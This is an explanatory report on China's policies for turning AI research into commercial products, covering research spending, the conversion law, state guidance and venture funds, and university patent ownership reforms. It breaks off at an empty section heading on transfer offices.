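# Converting basic AI research into commercial products in China: state programmes, university-industry links and the evidence on speed

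## What does converting AI research into products mean in China?

Converting AI research into products means turning a laboratory result, such as a better way to train a neural network, into something that people buy or use. In China, this is also an area of government policy, with its own statute and a place in the five-year plans. Officials call it the "transformation of scientific and technological achievements" (科技成果转化), which translators often shorten to "conversion".

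China's policy of turning research into products is decades older than the current wave of AI, and it covers crops and machine tools as much as software. AI became one of its main priorities in 2017. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched AI Plus, an initiative to spread AI through the whole economy, with targets for 2027 and 2030.

### From a theorem to a video generator

Chinese statisticians sort research spending into three types. The National Bureau of Statistics defines them in its yearly communiqué on science spending, *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026). Basic research is experimental or theoretical work that seeks the principles behind observable facts, with no particular application in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical purpose. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new products or processes, or to improve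 old ones. A product is any result of this work that people outside the laboratory can buy or use.

Diffusion models, the technique behind many AI image and video generators, show all of these stages. Engineers add random noise to a picture in many small steps until only noise remains, and train a neural network to reverse the process. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and use the network to remove it step by step. In early 2022 this could take thousands of steps per picture, which made it slow and expensive.

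Each backward step needs a best guess at the slightly cleaner picture and a variance, the amount of randomness to allow around that guess. Researchers had mostly set the variance by hand. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), at Tsinghua University and Renmin University in Beijing, proved in *Analytic-DPM* that the best variance has an exact formula. The only unknown in it is the score, roughly the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. A trained diffusion model already estimates the score, so the variance can be calculated without further training. In their tests, 50 steps or fewer gave pictures of comparable quality, 20 to 80 times faster than the full run.

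This work is about as close to basic research as the example gets. The theorem applies to a class of models, not a product. But the team wanted faster generation from the start, so a strict statistician might classify the work as applied research. Much of machine learning is similarly hard to classify as basic or applied.

Eight months later, *All are Worth Words* (Bao, Nie and colleagues, 2022) addressed the more concrete question of which neural network to use inside a diffusion model. The usual choice was the U-Net, which other researchers had designed for medical images. Bao and Nie's team replaced it with U-ViT, a version of the transformer, the design behind large language models. U-ViT cuts the noisy picture into patches and processes them, the text description and the step number as one sequence. This is applied research in the bureau's sense, since the new knowledge had a definite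 use.

The research became a product in May 2024, when *Vidu* (2024) introduced a video generator built around U-ViT that works from written descriptions. Many earlier systems were limited to clips of about four seconds. Vidu could produce 16 seconds in high definition, largely because a transformer can process sequences of varying length. Most of the remaining work was development, including a compressor to shrink the video data and a separate model to caption the training videos, because people could not label them all. The paper acknowledges the data and product teams at Shengshu, a Chinese AI company, as well as the National Natural Science Foundation of China and Tsinghua's computing centre.

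Each of these papers cites the one before it, but a citation is weak evidence that the later work depended on the earlier. Vidu might well have appeared without the 2022 theorem.

### How much China spends on basic research

In 2025 China spent 283.5 billion yuan on basic research, or 7.21 per cent of its total spending on research and development, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. Applied research took 11.3 per cent and experimental development 81.5 per cent. Basic research's share rose by a third of a percentage point in a year. Spending on applied research, the stage at which researchers first find a use for a result, grew by only 3.2 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent for basic research.

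Basic research makes up seven per cent of China's research spending, which is low for a rich or nearly rich country. Luo Qiushi, a statistician at the bureau, put China's total research spending at 3.5 times Japan's and its basic research spending at about 2.3 times Japan's, in a commentary included in Liu (2026), *2025年全国共投入研究与试验发展经费突破3.9万亿 保持稳定增长趋势*. Those ratios imply that Japan's share is around 11 per cent. In absolute terms, only the United States spends more than China on basic research.

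The 7.21 per cent figure covers all sciences, so the share within AI could be quite different. It is also a poor guide to how quickly research becomes products, because a country with a huge manufacturing sector will spend heavily on development whether or not that work starts from university findings.

### What the law counts as conversion, and the three routes

The National People's Congress's *Law on Promoting the Conversion of Scientific and Technological Achievements* (2015), an amended version of a 1996 statute, restricts "achievements" to results "with practical value". Conversion is everything that happens after such a result, from further testing and development to new products and new industries. The law therefore probably covers a network design like U-ViT but not a bare theorem about variances.

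Article 16 lets the owner of a research result develop it with its own money, sell it, license it, contribute it to a joint project with a partner, or put it into a company in return for shares. The parties can also agree on any other arrangement. For AI, these options and the routine dealings around them fall into three routes.

On the patent route, a university or institute owns an invention that its staff made at work, and a firm buys or licenses it. Each deal has a contract and usually a price, so deals on this route are the easiest to count.

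In a spin-off, researchers start a company based on their own laboratory's work. The university can contribute the technology in exchange for shares instead of cash.

The last route is through people and published methods. A doctoral student takes a job at a firm, a professor advises one part time, or an engineer reads a paper and has the method running within days. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, spread in the same way. The law encourages staff exchanges and joint laboratories, but reading a paper is not among the methods in Article 16 and involves no contract. For the variance theorem, Bao and colleagues list a joint Tsinghua-Huawei AI centre among their affiliations, and Bao did the work during an internship at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab. Huawei therefore had access to the idea before it was public, but this would not appear in a register of patent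 sales.

At a press conference in September 2026, the vice minister of science and technology, Zhang Guangjun, promised to end the habit of producing results first and looking for applications afterwards (Xinhua, *China outlines sci-tech priorities for 2026-2030 to underpin high-quality development*, 2026). The government plans to direct research towards demand from the outset, with firms in the lead, and to build platforms for proof-of-concept work and pilot-scale testing. Directing research towards demand is hard to reconcile with the statisticians' definition of basic research as work with no use in view. The same officials also promised more basic research, but did not explain how the two aims fit together.

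### Who does what

The Ministry of Science and Technology plans national research programmes and leads conversion policy. The Ministry of Education supervises the universities and has a large say in how they judge their staff, which strongly influences whether professors pursue papers or patents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals with manufacturers, telecoms and software firms. The National Development and Reform Commission ranks above these ministries in economic matters. It drafts the five-year plans and coordinates initiatives that involve several ministries, including AI Plus.

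The patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration, grants patents and surveys their owners about what they do with them. Before a company can offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it must register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This step is called generative AI filing.

Basic research has a dedicated funder, the National Natural Science Foundation, which supported both the U-ViT and the Vidu work. The government has budgeted 41.86 billion yuan for the foundation's grants in 2026, 2.4 billion more than it spent in 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Local governments are legally responsible for converting research into products in their own regions, and they accounted for 66 per cent of all government spending on science and technology in 2025. Many also run government guidance funds,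 which use state money to attract other investors and steer them to chosen industries.

Companies carried out 77.4 per cent of China's research by value in 2025, government institutes 11.6 per cent and universities 8.7 per cent. Universities have a larger share of basic research, where they supplied half of the year's growth, according to Liu. AI also has state-backed research institutes, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which are outside the ordinary university structure and train their own large models. Big private firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, do research in house, and can publish a method and turn it into a product in their own apps without involving a university or a ministry.

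Scholars of innovation call the interplay of state, industry and universities a "triple helix". *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025) uses interviews with experts to adapt this model to Chinese AI, and places national, regional and local government at the centre. It finds the system strongest in consumer services. The paper treats AI as a narrow, single-task technology, so it describes the years before large language models, and private firms may well deserve a bigger place in the model now.

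### How the system came about, 1985 to 2017

Under the planned economy, state institutes did research, state factories made goods, and ministries were supposed to connect the two. The Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, stopped much of the research. The reform that still shapes the system came in 1985, when the Communist Party's Central Committee resolved that "scientific and technological work must be oriented toward contributing to economic construction". The government pushed institutes towards closer ties with enterprises and made many of them responsible for their own profits and losses. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *China's Science and Technology Innovation Policies* (2026) traces this history and is the source of the translation.

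In March 1986 four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, to urge a national effort to keep up with foreign high technology. This led to the 863 programme, named after the year and month of the letter, which funded work in fields such as biotechnology, lasers, automation and computing. By 2001 it had supported about 5,200 projects, which produced more than 47,000 papers and more than 2,000 patents. These counts don't measure how much of the work was used, but some technology did reach industry. For example, an automation centre at Tsinghua passed its technology to more than 50 factories.

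The Torch programme of 1988 set up high-tech zones where firms could bring research results to market, beginning with the Zhongguancun district of Beijing, next to China's leading universities. By the end of 2023, China had 178 national high-tech zones.

In May 1996, legislators passed a law setting out rights and rewards for converting research into products. State universities still needed official approval to dispose of their inventions until a 2015 revision removed that requirement.

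In July 2017 the State Council published a national plan for AI, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It called for China to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also tied these scientific ambitions to sales, with targets for the core AI industry to reach 150 billion yuan, 400 billion and 1 trillion by the same dates. That November Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, predicted that China would catch up by 2020, pull ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030.

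### Four measures that can disagree

Schmidt was talking about how good Chinese AI would be, while conversion policy is mostly about how much research reaches use and how soon. Arguments about these subjects involve four measures, and people often quote one as if it were another.

- The **industrialisation rate** is the share of patents that their owners use to make products, as the patent office reports it. It ignores time, and it ignores everything that nobody patented.
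- The **conversion lag** is the time between a research result and its first use in a product. For Vidu it is 20 months from the U-ViT paper or 28 from the variance theorem, so the choice of starting point matters a lot.
- The **capability gap** is the number of months that pass before a Chinese model matches the best earlier American one on the same tests. It concerns the quality of models, wherever the research behind them came from.
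- The **adoption share** is the share of firms or people who use a technology. It can change severalfold with the definition of "use".

Different measures of how well a country converts AI research into products can give very different impressions. In a hypothetical country, universities hold 1,000 AI patents and firms make products with 50 of them, so the industrialisation rate is 5 per cent, which looks poor. But the firms' engineers follow the research closely, and new methods appear in their apps after four months on average, which looks very fast. The models in those apps match the best American models of a year ago, so the capability gap is 12 months. Sixty per cent of firms have tried AI at least once and 10 per cent use it every week, so the adoption share is 60 or 10 per cent, depending on how adoption is defined.

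These numbers are all correct. The low patent figure and the short lag have the same cause: firms that can use a method from a published paper for free have little reason to buy a patent. If the government told universities to stop paying to maintain patents that nobody wants, and they let 500 lapse, the 50 useful ones would remain and the industrialisation rate would double to 10 per cent without any new products.

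## Which state programmes pay for conversion, and with what effect?

The Chinese state supports the conversion of AI research into products by giving grants for research, buying shares in young companies, giving away computing power and paying for finished software. By one estimate, funds with state money in them put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Economists have fairly good evidence that some of this support led firms to release more products, but much weaker evidence on whether those products were worth the money.

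### Research grants

Ministries and foundations award grants by publishing a list of topics and choosing among applications from university teams and firms. The state takes no shares in return. The 2017 AI plan added a national "major project" for AI that distributes money in this way. Scientists helped to shape the plan. After Xi Jinping addressed China's science and engineering academies in 2014, Pan Yunhe, a vice president of the engineering academy, formed a team to work on long-term AI strategy. Parts of the plan have almost the same wording as a paper Pan published, according to Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a New York Times article.

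Figures on AI grants are scarce. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites a provisional estimate that the Chinese government invested up to $10 billion in AI research and development in 2018. That figure covers all public programmes, and the 2017 plan's grants would be only part of it.

Research grants normally cover work only up to the research result, so someone else has to pay to turn that result into a product. In January 2025, the State Council General Office asked officials to link national research projects with the investment funds that pay for later stages (*Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council*, 2025). Planning officials also want companies to lead more national projects, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), so the firm that hopes to sell the product would help choose the research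 question.

### How guidance funds work

Government guidance funds buy shares in companies. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) dates these funds to 2005. According to Beraja and colleagues, local governments created an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018, but 115 a year after that, as the economy slowed and the central government tightened the rules.

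Most of the money passes through at least two funds before it reaches a company. A city or province sets up a parent fund with tax revenue and income from land sales. The parent fund takes stakes in smaller sub-funds, whose managers raise the rest of the money elsewhere and then pick the companies. In January 2026, for example, three parent funds in Shanghai chose 17 sub-funds, six of which specialise in AI, from 53 applicants. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) puts the parent funds' share at 4.71 billion yuan out of 22.89 billion, so each yuan from the city's funds comes with nearly four from other investors. In April 2026 Guangzhou launched a 20-billion-yuan AI fund that is also intended to attract larger sums from other investors (Song, *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*, 2026).

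The other investors often belong to the state too. Chinese documents call their money "social capital" (社会资本), a term that includes investment by state-owned enterprises and state-run banks, according to the translator of the State Council's rules.

Who chooses the companies depends on the fund. In the structure that Beraja and colleagues describe as typical, a government agency is the general partner, which makes the partnership's decisions, and it can veto investments. The 2025 rules favour professional managers, whom governments should select competitively and then mostly just monitor. Officials still decide which industries a fund may invest in. Many funds have also had to invest a set share of their money in the place that financed them, but the rules encourage governments to reduce or drop this quota.

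All investors in a fund share its losses, and the rules call for dividing them fairly between state and other investors. The rules also tell governments not to judge fund managers by the profit or loss of a single project or year, and encourage exempting managers from liability if they did their checks properly. Without that protection, a manager has more to fear from backing a start-up that fails than from missing one that succeeds.

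### The national AI fund and the venture fund

In January 2025 the industry and finance ministries set up a national fund for AI alone, with 60.06 billion yuan to invest over 13 years. Zhang (2025) reported that 60 billion yuan of this came from the third phase of the "Big Fund", the state's investment fund for the chip industry. The ministries intended the money for early-stage projects (Cao, 2025).

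It is hard to tell what the fund has invested in. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) reported that Wei Wei, an industry ministry official, had announced that the fund had backed a batch of projects, but Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) pointed out that Wei named neither the companies nor the sums. One deal is public. TechNode's *Kuaishou's Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reported on 1 September that Kling, the AI video unit of the short-video company Kuaishou, had agreed to take the fund on as an investor. Kling is part of a large listed company, so it is not an obvious early-stage project.

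The national venture capital guidance fund, which the National Development and Reform Commission and the finance ministry launched on 26 December 2025, is larger and covers advanced technology in general. The central government put in 100 billion yuan. This money goes to three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and from there to a planned 600 or more sub-funds. Its design tries to correct several faults of the older funds. Ouyang (2025), in *State VC fund primed to back future sectors*, lists the main rules:

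- Sub-funds must put at least 70 per cent of their capital into companies at the seed or early stage.
- The average sub-fund may not exceed 1 billion yuan, which should keep managers interested in small companies.
- No regional fund may be the largest investor in a sub-fund.

The fund will last 20 years, with ten for investing and ten for selling its shares, according to *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025). The finance ministry says it will judge the fund by policy results and compliance, not short-term profits.

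Officials expect the fund to reach 1 trillion yuan, ten times the central government's contribution, once other investors have joined at each level. That looks ambitious, since 600 sub-funds of 1 billion yuan each would total only 600 billion. Reports differ on the size of the three regional funds. Ouyang puts them at more than 50 billion yuan in total, while China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) puts them at more than 50 billion each. The higher figure is probably closer, because Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, gives registered sizes of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan each.

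### Free computing, pilot bases and the plans to 2030

Training an AI model takes a great deal of computing, which young companies usually have to rent. Beijing's city government offers free computing worth tens of millions of dollars to companies in a technology park on the city's outskirts, according to Enikos. This works like a grant that firms can spend only on computing. It also gives companies a reason to settle in Beijing, so the subsidy may partly draw firms away from other cities.

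The central government may build computing capacity on a far larger scale. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres, according to ZN.ua's Ukrainian summary, *Китай витратить $295 млрд на новий ШІ-проєкт*. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. State-owned telecoms companies such as China Mobile would run most of the centres. Officials were still in early discussions, so the plan's size could change.

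National AI application pilot bases support a later step, getting a model that works in the laboratory to work in, say, a power station. Each base brings together computing, models and data for one sector so that firms can solve shared problems and agree on technical standards. The first sectors are manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare. Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, told China Daily that AI in factories is held back mainly by strict demands on data and reliability, differences between production lines, and cost, rather than by weak models. If Yang is right, the bases address the right problem. Planning commission officials have promised more bases but, in China Daily's account, gave no budget.

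The bases are part of the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which puts technological self-reliance at the centre of economic strategy, according to the Hindustan Times. Under the plan, the government will also prepare high-quality datasets for AI training and continue AI Plus. It expects the combined output of six "emerging pillar industries", including chips and biomedicine, to grow from nearly 6 trillion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 trillion in 2030.

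In September 2026 the industry ministry and the planning commission added a five-year plan for the electronics industry. According to CursDeGuvernare, a Romanian news site, the plan targets revenue of more than 30 trillion yuan by 2030 and promises substantially more computing supply. It also calls for AI chips, large models and databases to work together better, which would save companies from rebuilding their software each time they change chips.

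Revenue targets like these are a weak test of conversion policy. Wei Wei put the core AI industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, above the 2017 plan's target for 2030. The growth is probably real, but the total depends on which companies the ministry counts as core AI firms, and it doesn't measure how much of the revenue came from Chinese research.

### State purchasing and police data

Chinese government bodies are also large buyers of AI, spending about $5.6 billion a year on it, according to the study of government venture capital. Selling to them brings a firm revenue without giving up shares, and may also give it access to data. Facial recognition firms, for example, need video of many faces from many angles, and police forces have more of that than any private company.

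Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether police data helps firms make products for other customers. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for their names. In one contract, from August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. To count products, they used the software releases that firms must register with the industry ministry, and trained a neural network to sort the releases by type of customer.

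Comparing firms that won police contracts with firms that didn't would have been misleading, because police forces may simply choose better firms. The economists therefore compared two groups of winners. They called a contract "data-rich" if the local area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median when the police awarded it, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. Both kinds bring money, reputation and official contacts, but a data-rich contract should bring more video. This is a triple-differences design, because it compares firms before and after a contract, with and without one at a given date, and with more or less data. The equation is:

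$$y_{it} = \sum_T \beta_{1T}\,T_{it}\,Data_i + \sum_T \beta_{2T}\,T_{it} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*y* is the total number of commercial products that firm *i* has released by half-year *t*. The *T* terms mark the number of half-years before or after the firm's first police contract, and *Data* is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 otherwise. The *α* terms control for anything that affects all firms in a given half-year, such as a new national policy, and the *γ* terms control for lasting differences between firms. *ε* is the error. The result of interest is *β₁*, the extra products that follow a data-rich contract.

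After three years, firms with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products than the model would otherwise predict. Firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more than that (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9), a gain of 20.2 per cent over their earlier level. The difference was about one product after a year, fell to half a product at 18 months, when it was not statistically different from zero, and then rose again. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 extra government products, so the commercial gains did not come at the expense of police work.

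The firms that won data-rich contracts were older and had more capital than the others, but the two groups' product counts did not differ significantly in the two years before the contract. Controlling for size, age and past output barely changed the result, which also held for major releases alone.

The economists measured data only indirectly, by counting cameras, and could not see what video each firm received. The neural network identified the customer type correctly only 72 per cent of the time. A registered product may also never sell, although firms with more registered software tended to have higher valuations. My main doubt is whether the result applies to today's AI. Street video is ideal for training facial recognition but of little use for a chatbot, so language model firms may gain much less from police work.

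### What $184 billion of government venture capital bought

The $184 billion figure almost certainly comes from a study of government venture capital by Beraja, Yang, Yuchtman and Wenwei Peng, because the study's total and years match those that journalists quote. The economists listed 1,863 government funds. Because 73 per cent of the money went through intermediate funds, they had to trace shareholdings through up to four layers of other funds to reach companies that make something.

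One study found that government funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms over 24 years, through more than 20,000 transactions, with most of the growth after 2015. It identified AI firms by searching company registrations for keywords that include "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million Chinese companies matched, so the total includes much that few people would call AI research.

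At the time of investment, the average firm in a private fund's portfolio had produced three times as much AI software as one in a government fund's. Firms with government investors then increased their software output faster, by around 500 per cent by the end of 2023, but they started from a low base and still ended with less software in total than firms with private investors.

Of the 9,623 firms, 4,115 also had private investors, and government money came first in about 71 per cent of these cases. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in a firm directly than when its money had arrived through another fund. The difference was largest for firms that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues take this to mean that private investors learn something useful from a direct government investment, perhaps that the firm fits coming policy.

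The order of investment is weak evidence by itself, since many government funds are told to invest early and would often come first even if private investors ignored them. The difference between direct and indirect investments is stronger evidence, though officials may invest directly in the firms they already expect to succeed. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the study, concludes that it is still unclear whether the gains in innovation justify the spending.

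### State money and private money

State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. Chen (2026) takes these figures from the data provider Zerone in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. The share rose partly because other investors left. Wang reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to roughly 20 per cent in 2023, as relations with the United States worsened. New financial rules in 2018 also cut off much of the domestic private money.

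Investors with government links took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data in JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026). State and private investors often buy into the same company. Fortune (2026) describes state-backed capital as the anchor of some of the biggest rounds, with private Chinese investors also taking part. DeepSeek's round of nearly $16 billion in October 2026 included both technology investors and state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. That round was larger than the $10 billion to $11 billion that PitchBook counts for all Chinese AI deals in a typical recent year.

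These figures leave out what big companies spend from their own revenue. A research institute at China Telecom expects Chinese technology companies to spend almost 600 billion yuan on AI in 2026, CursDeGuvernare reports. The national AI fund, spread evenly over its 13 years, comes to less than 5 billion yuan a year, under 1 per cent of that spending. So the state dominates funding for start-ups, but not the conversion that large firms pay for themselves.

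American private investment in AI reached $285 billion in 2025, according to Enikos. That is about 1.5 times what Chinese government funds invested in AI firms over 24 years, even on the broad definition.

### Is the money wasted?

Critics say that local governments copy each other, that money and machines sit idle, and that fund managers avoid risk. Much of the evidence comes from the Chinese government. The State Council's 2025 rules forbid a government, in principle, to set up two funds for the same industry. They also require finance departments to prevent money from lying unused in funds, and they ban funds whose purpose is to lure companies from elsewhere. The trial rules in *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026) again warn against copycat competition and against driving out other investors. Such rules suggest that these problems exist, but they don't show how large the problems are.

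Wang writes that guidance funds nominally run for 15 to 20 years but usually work to much shorter horizons, partly because national managers delegate decisions to regional governments and private firms. Martin argues in *China's Impatient State Capital Impedes the Innovations It Aims to Promote* that attempts to build a system of patient capital have had limited success. Ma reported in *Top Chinese political journal calls for 'patient capital' amid AI investment frenzy* that the Communist Party's main theoretical journal ran commentaries in favour of patient capital on three consecutive days in July 2026.

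Critics also cite the roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that closed or deregistered within two years. The industry ministry counts just over 6,600 AI firms in the whole country, so the 80,000 must come from a much wider definition, and the two figures are not comparable. The closures would be about 6 per cent of the 1.4 million firms in the venture capital study, which is not alarming for young companies.

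Defenders of state funding usually reply that it draws in private investors, and the venture capital study gives this some support. Wang offers a different defence, that China also used state capital to build its solar panel and electric car industries, and that what looks like a financial bubble may be industrial policy working as intended. On this view, many firms can fail as long as a strong industry survives. This is a reasonable argument about industries, but it makes the policy hard to fault, because almost any number of failures would be consistent with it.

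The funds' own figures don't show whether state money draws in private investors. Shanghai's ratio is nearly four outside yuan to each of its own, but some or all of the outside money could come from state-owned enterprises and state banks. A private manager may also be investing mostly state money. To test the effect, researchers would need to trace each investor's money back to its owner and know what would have happened without the state's investment.

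If Shanghai scored its 53 applicants, researchers could estimate the effect of the city's money by comparing the managers who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. If the losers raised as much private money and their companies released as many products, the city's contribution changed little. If they gave up or backed only safe, established firms, it probably made a difference. The claim that data centres sit idle is easier to check, because operators know how much of their capacity customers use. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester Research, expects the proposed national network to pool scattered regional computing resources, which would help if some cities have spare machines while firms elsewhere wait for them.

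## How does a university invention reach a company, and how often?

The state funds much of the research in Chinese universities, but a company that wants to use a patented result has to buy or license it from the university. Since 2015 the government has changed the rules several times to make such deals easier and pay inventors more. According to official figures, 3.9 per cent of university invention patents were used in products in 2022, and 10.1 per cent at the end of 2025. Some of that rise is probably real, but the two figures seem to come from different kinds of count.

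An imaginary example shows how the rules work. A team at a state university in Beijing has trained a neural network to find cracks in railway track using footage from cheap cameras. The university has patented the method, and an equipment maker offers 10 million yuan for a licence.

### Who owns the invention and who can sell it

State universities own the results that their staff produce as part of their job or mainly with university equipment, and the National People's Congress's conversion law covers all such results. A research team may develop its method itself under an agreement with the university, but the university still owns it. The law forbids staff to pass the technology to a company without permission.

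A plan issued in 2024 introduced a rule that research teams must name any state grant that paid for their work when they apply for a patent, so that the patent office can track what becomes of publicly funded inventions. If a university leaves a patent from a state-funded project unused for more than five years without good reason, the state may use it for free or let companies do so.

Before 2015 the 10-million-yuan licence would probably have needed a ministry's approval. Wan Gang, then the science minister, told reporters that an institute had to ask the Ministry of Education before selling technology for more than 5 million yuan (Cheng, 2016, *Projects opening to overseas researchers*). Research institutions also had to hand their gains to the treasury, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law spurring academic inventions* (2015), so they had little reason to sell their technology.

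Since the 2015 revision of China's technology transfer law, state universities have made their own decisions on deals to transfer inventions to companies, and have kept all the income. Under the State Council's 2016 implementing rules, these deals need neither approval nor registration unless they involve state secrets or national security. The rules also call for a university's leaders to decide major cases together.

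The rules on deals for shares took longer to loosen, because shares that a university accepts in a company become state-owned equity. The finance ministry did not let universities transfer that equity without its approval until September 2019, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency.

### How the parties set a price

The university can negotiate a price with the equipment maker, list the invention on a technology exchange or hold an auction. If it negotiates, it must announce the technology's name and proposed price inside the university so that colleagues can object.

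A state university's patents are state property, and nobody knows in advance what a new method is worth. If the equipment maker went on to earn 500 million yuan from its crack detector, an auditor might ask why the university had accepted 10 million. Economic Daily's *多方合作唤醒“沉睡”专利* (2025) reports that patent officials list fear of such questions among the main reasons patents go unused.

Since 2019 universities have been free to decide whether to commission a formal valuation. A valuation still protects the people who sign the contract, so cautious leaders have a reason to order one. Later rules therefore try to protect leaders directly. Under the ownership pilots that began in 2020, leaders who did their job carefully and took no illicit gain can avoid punishment for mistakes over price, valuation or the assignment of rights.

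### How they split 10 million yuan

When a university licenses or sells an invention, at least half of the net income must go to the people who made important contributions to creating it or bringing it to market. Universities can set their own terms, but state universities can't go below this minimum. The State Council repeated the rule in February 2016, as Reuters reported in *China looks to reward academic innovation to drive economic growth* (2016).

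The law doesn't define net income, so the contributors' share depends heavily on which costs the university deducts. In the railway example, if legal fees, patent fees and other costs come to 1 million yuan, 9 million remains and the contributors share at least 4.5 million before tax. The university keeps the rest and must spend it mainly on research and on converting other results. The contributors' bonus doesn't count towards the university's cap on total pay, so it doesn't reduce the money available for colleagues' salaries.

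If the equipment maker instead sets up a new company and pays with 10 million yuan worth of shares, the minimum applies to the shares. Measures that Beijing announced in 2026 raise that minimum from 50 to 70 per cent.

| Deal | Inventors get at least | University keeps at most |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for 10 million yuan, less 1 million in costs | 4.5 million in cash | 4.5 million in cash |
| 10 million yuan in shares, national minimum | 5 million in shares | 5 million in shares |
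| 10 million yuan in shares, Beijing's 2026 measures | 7 million in shares | 3 million in shares |

The shares could end up worth nothing or many times their first value, so the rows aren't equivalent. A licence this large is also unusual. Chinese universities signed 34,000 contracts to sell or license patents in 2024, worth 12.86 billion yuan in total, according to AcademicJobs (2026), a recruitment website. The average contract was worth about 380,000 yuan.

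### Ownership for researchers

Researchers get a bonus only after a deal, and until 2020 the university alone decided whether to make one. In May 2020 nine government bodies launched a pilot that gave researchers more control (China's Ministry of Science and Technology, *科技部等9部门印发《赋予科研人员职务科技成果所有权或长期使用权试点实施方案》的通知*, 2020). For three years, 40 universities and institutes could make researchers co-owners of their inventions or give them the right to use those inventions for at least ten years. The pilot covered software copyright and trade secrets as well as patents, which matters for AI because much of the value is often in the code. It excluded anything that might affect national security.

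To become co-owners, the railway team would first agree in writing how to divide any income among themselves, then apply through a representative. The university would approve the request and post an internal notice of it for at least 15 days. The team and the university would then sign a contract setting out how they would divide income, who would make decisions and who would pay the costs, including the fees that keep a patent in force. Teams had to choose between rights before a deal and a reward after it.

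The pilot accepted only inventions with a clear use and a definite taker. Because these inventions were already close to a deal, a high success rate would be weak evidence about the effect of ownership.

Local governments have since gone further, at different speeds. Anhui's pilot plan of December 2023 copies a model from the University of Science and Technology of China that combines a grant of rights, a transfer and an agreed share of later returns. Jiangsu's plan extends the reform to every publicly funded university and institute in the province. Under Guangzhou's guidance, the inventors' share should in principle be larger than the university's. If the railway team held 60 per cent and the income followed ownership, it would get 5.4 million of the 9 million yuan. Yunnan was still running the reform as a trial in October 2025, according to the Yunnan Department of Science and Technology's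 *云南省科学技术厅关于印发职务科技成果赋权改革等2个操作指引（试行）的通知* (2025).

By 2022, 55.4 per cent of Chinese universities had rules for giving researchers ownership of inventions or long-term rights to use them, according to the *2022年中国专利调查报告* (2022) from the patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA). Of the universities with such rules, 48.2 per cent offered long-term use rights and 48.1 per cent joint ownership, but only 8.9 per cent offered full ownership.

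In the same survey, researchers' most common worry about the reform, reported by 34 per cent, was that companies wouldn't be keen to take on the inventions. Some feared that the price would be too low (31.6 per cent) or that a bad decision would bring legal or disciplinary trouble (25 per cent). Only 13.6 per cent were concerned about an unfair split with the university. Giving inventors a larger share addresses that last worry but not the most common one.

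### Beijing's 2026 measures

Beijing's education commission announced 18 measures on 28 March 2026. It sorts the obstacles to conversion into five groups: inventions that firms can't use, rules that get in the way, staff who lack the skills, weak incentives and fear of blame. Under the principle of "first grant rights, then exercise", a university can assign ownership or long-term use rights to inventors with no guarantee of revenue, and settle shares or royalties once the technology has matured. Universities will also record inventions separately from their other assets, which should shorten the approval process.

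Other measures concern careers. AcademicJobs reports that patent applications will no longer count in university staff assessments, while transfers to companies will count heavily. Technology transfer specialists get their own career ladder with professional titles, and students can count work on some prize-winning projects towards their degrees. These changes may matter more than the 70 per cent rule because they affect every researcher, not only those who have a buyer for their work. They also create an incentive to arrange transfers that no company needs.

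Under one Chinese government measure, universities are to count patents they own jointly with a company as already converted. Joint patents are more likely than most to end up in a product, but many never do, so the official conversion rate would overstate use if statisticians adopted the same rule.

### Transfer offices, test centres and alumni funds

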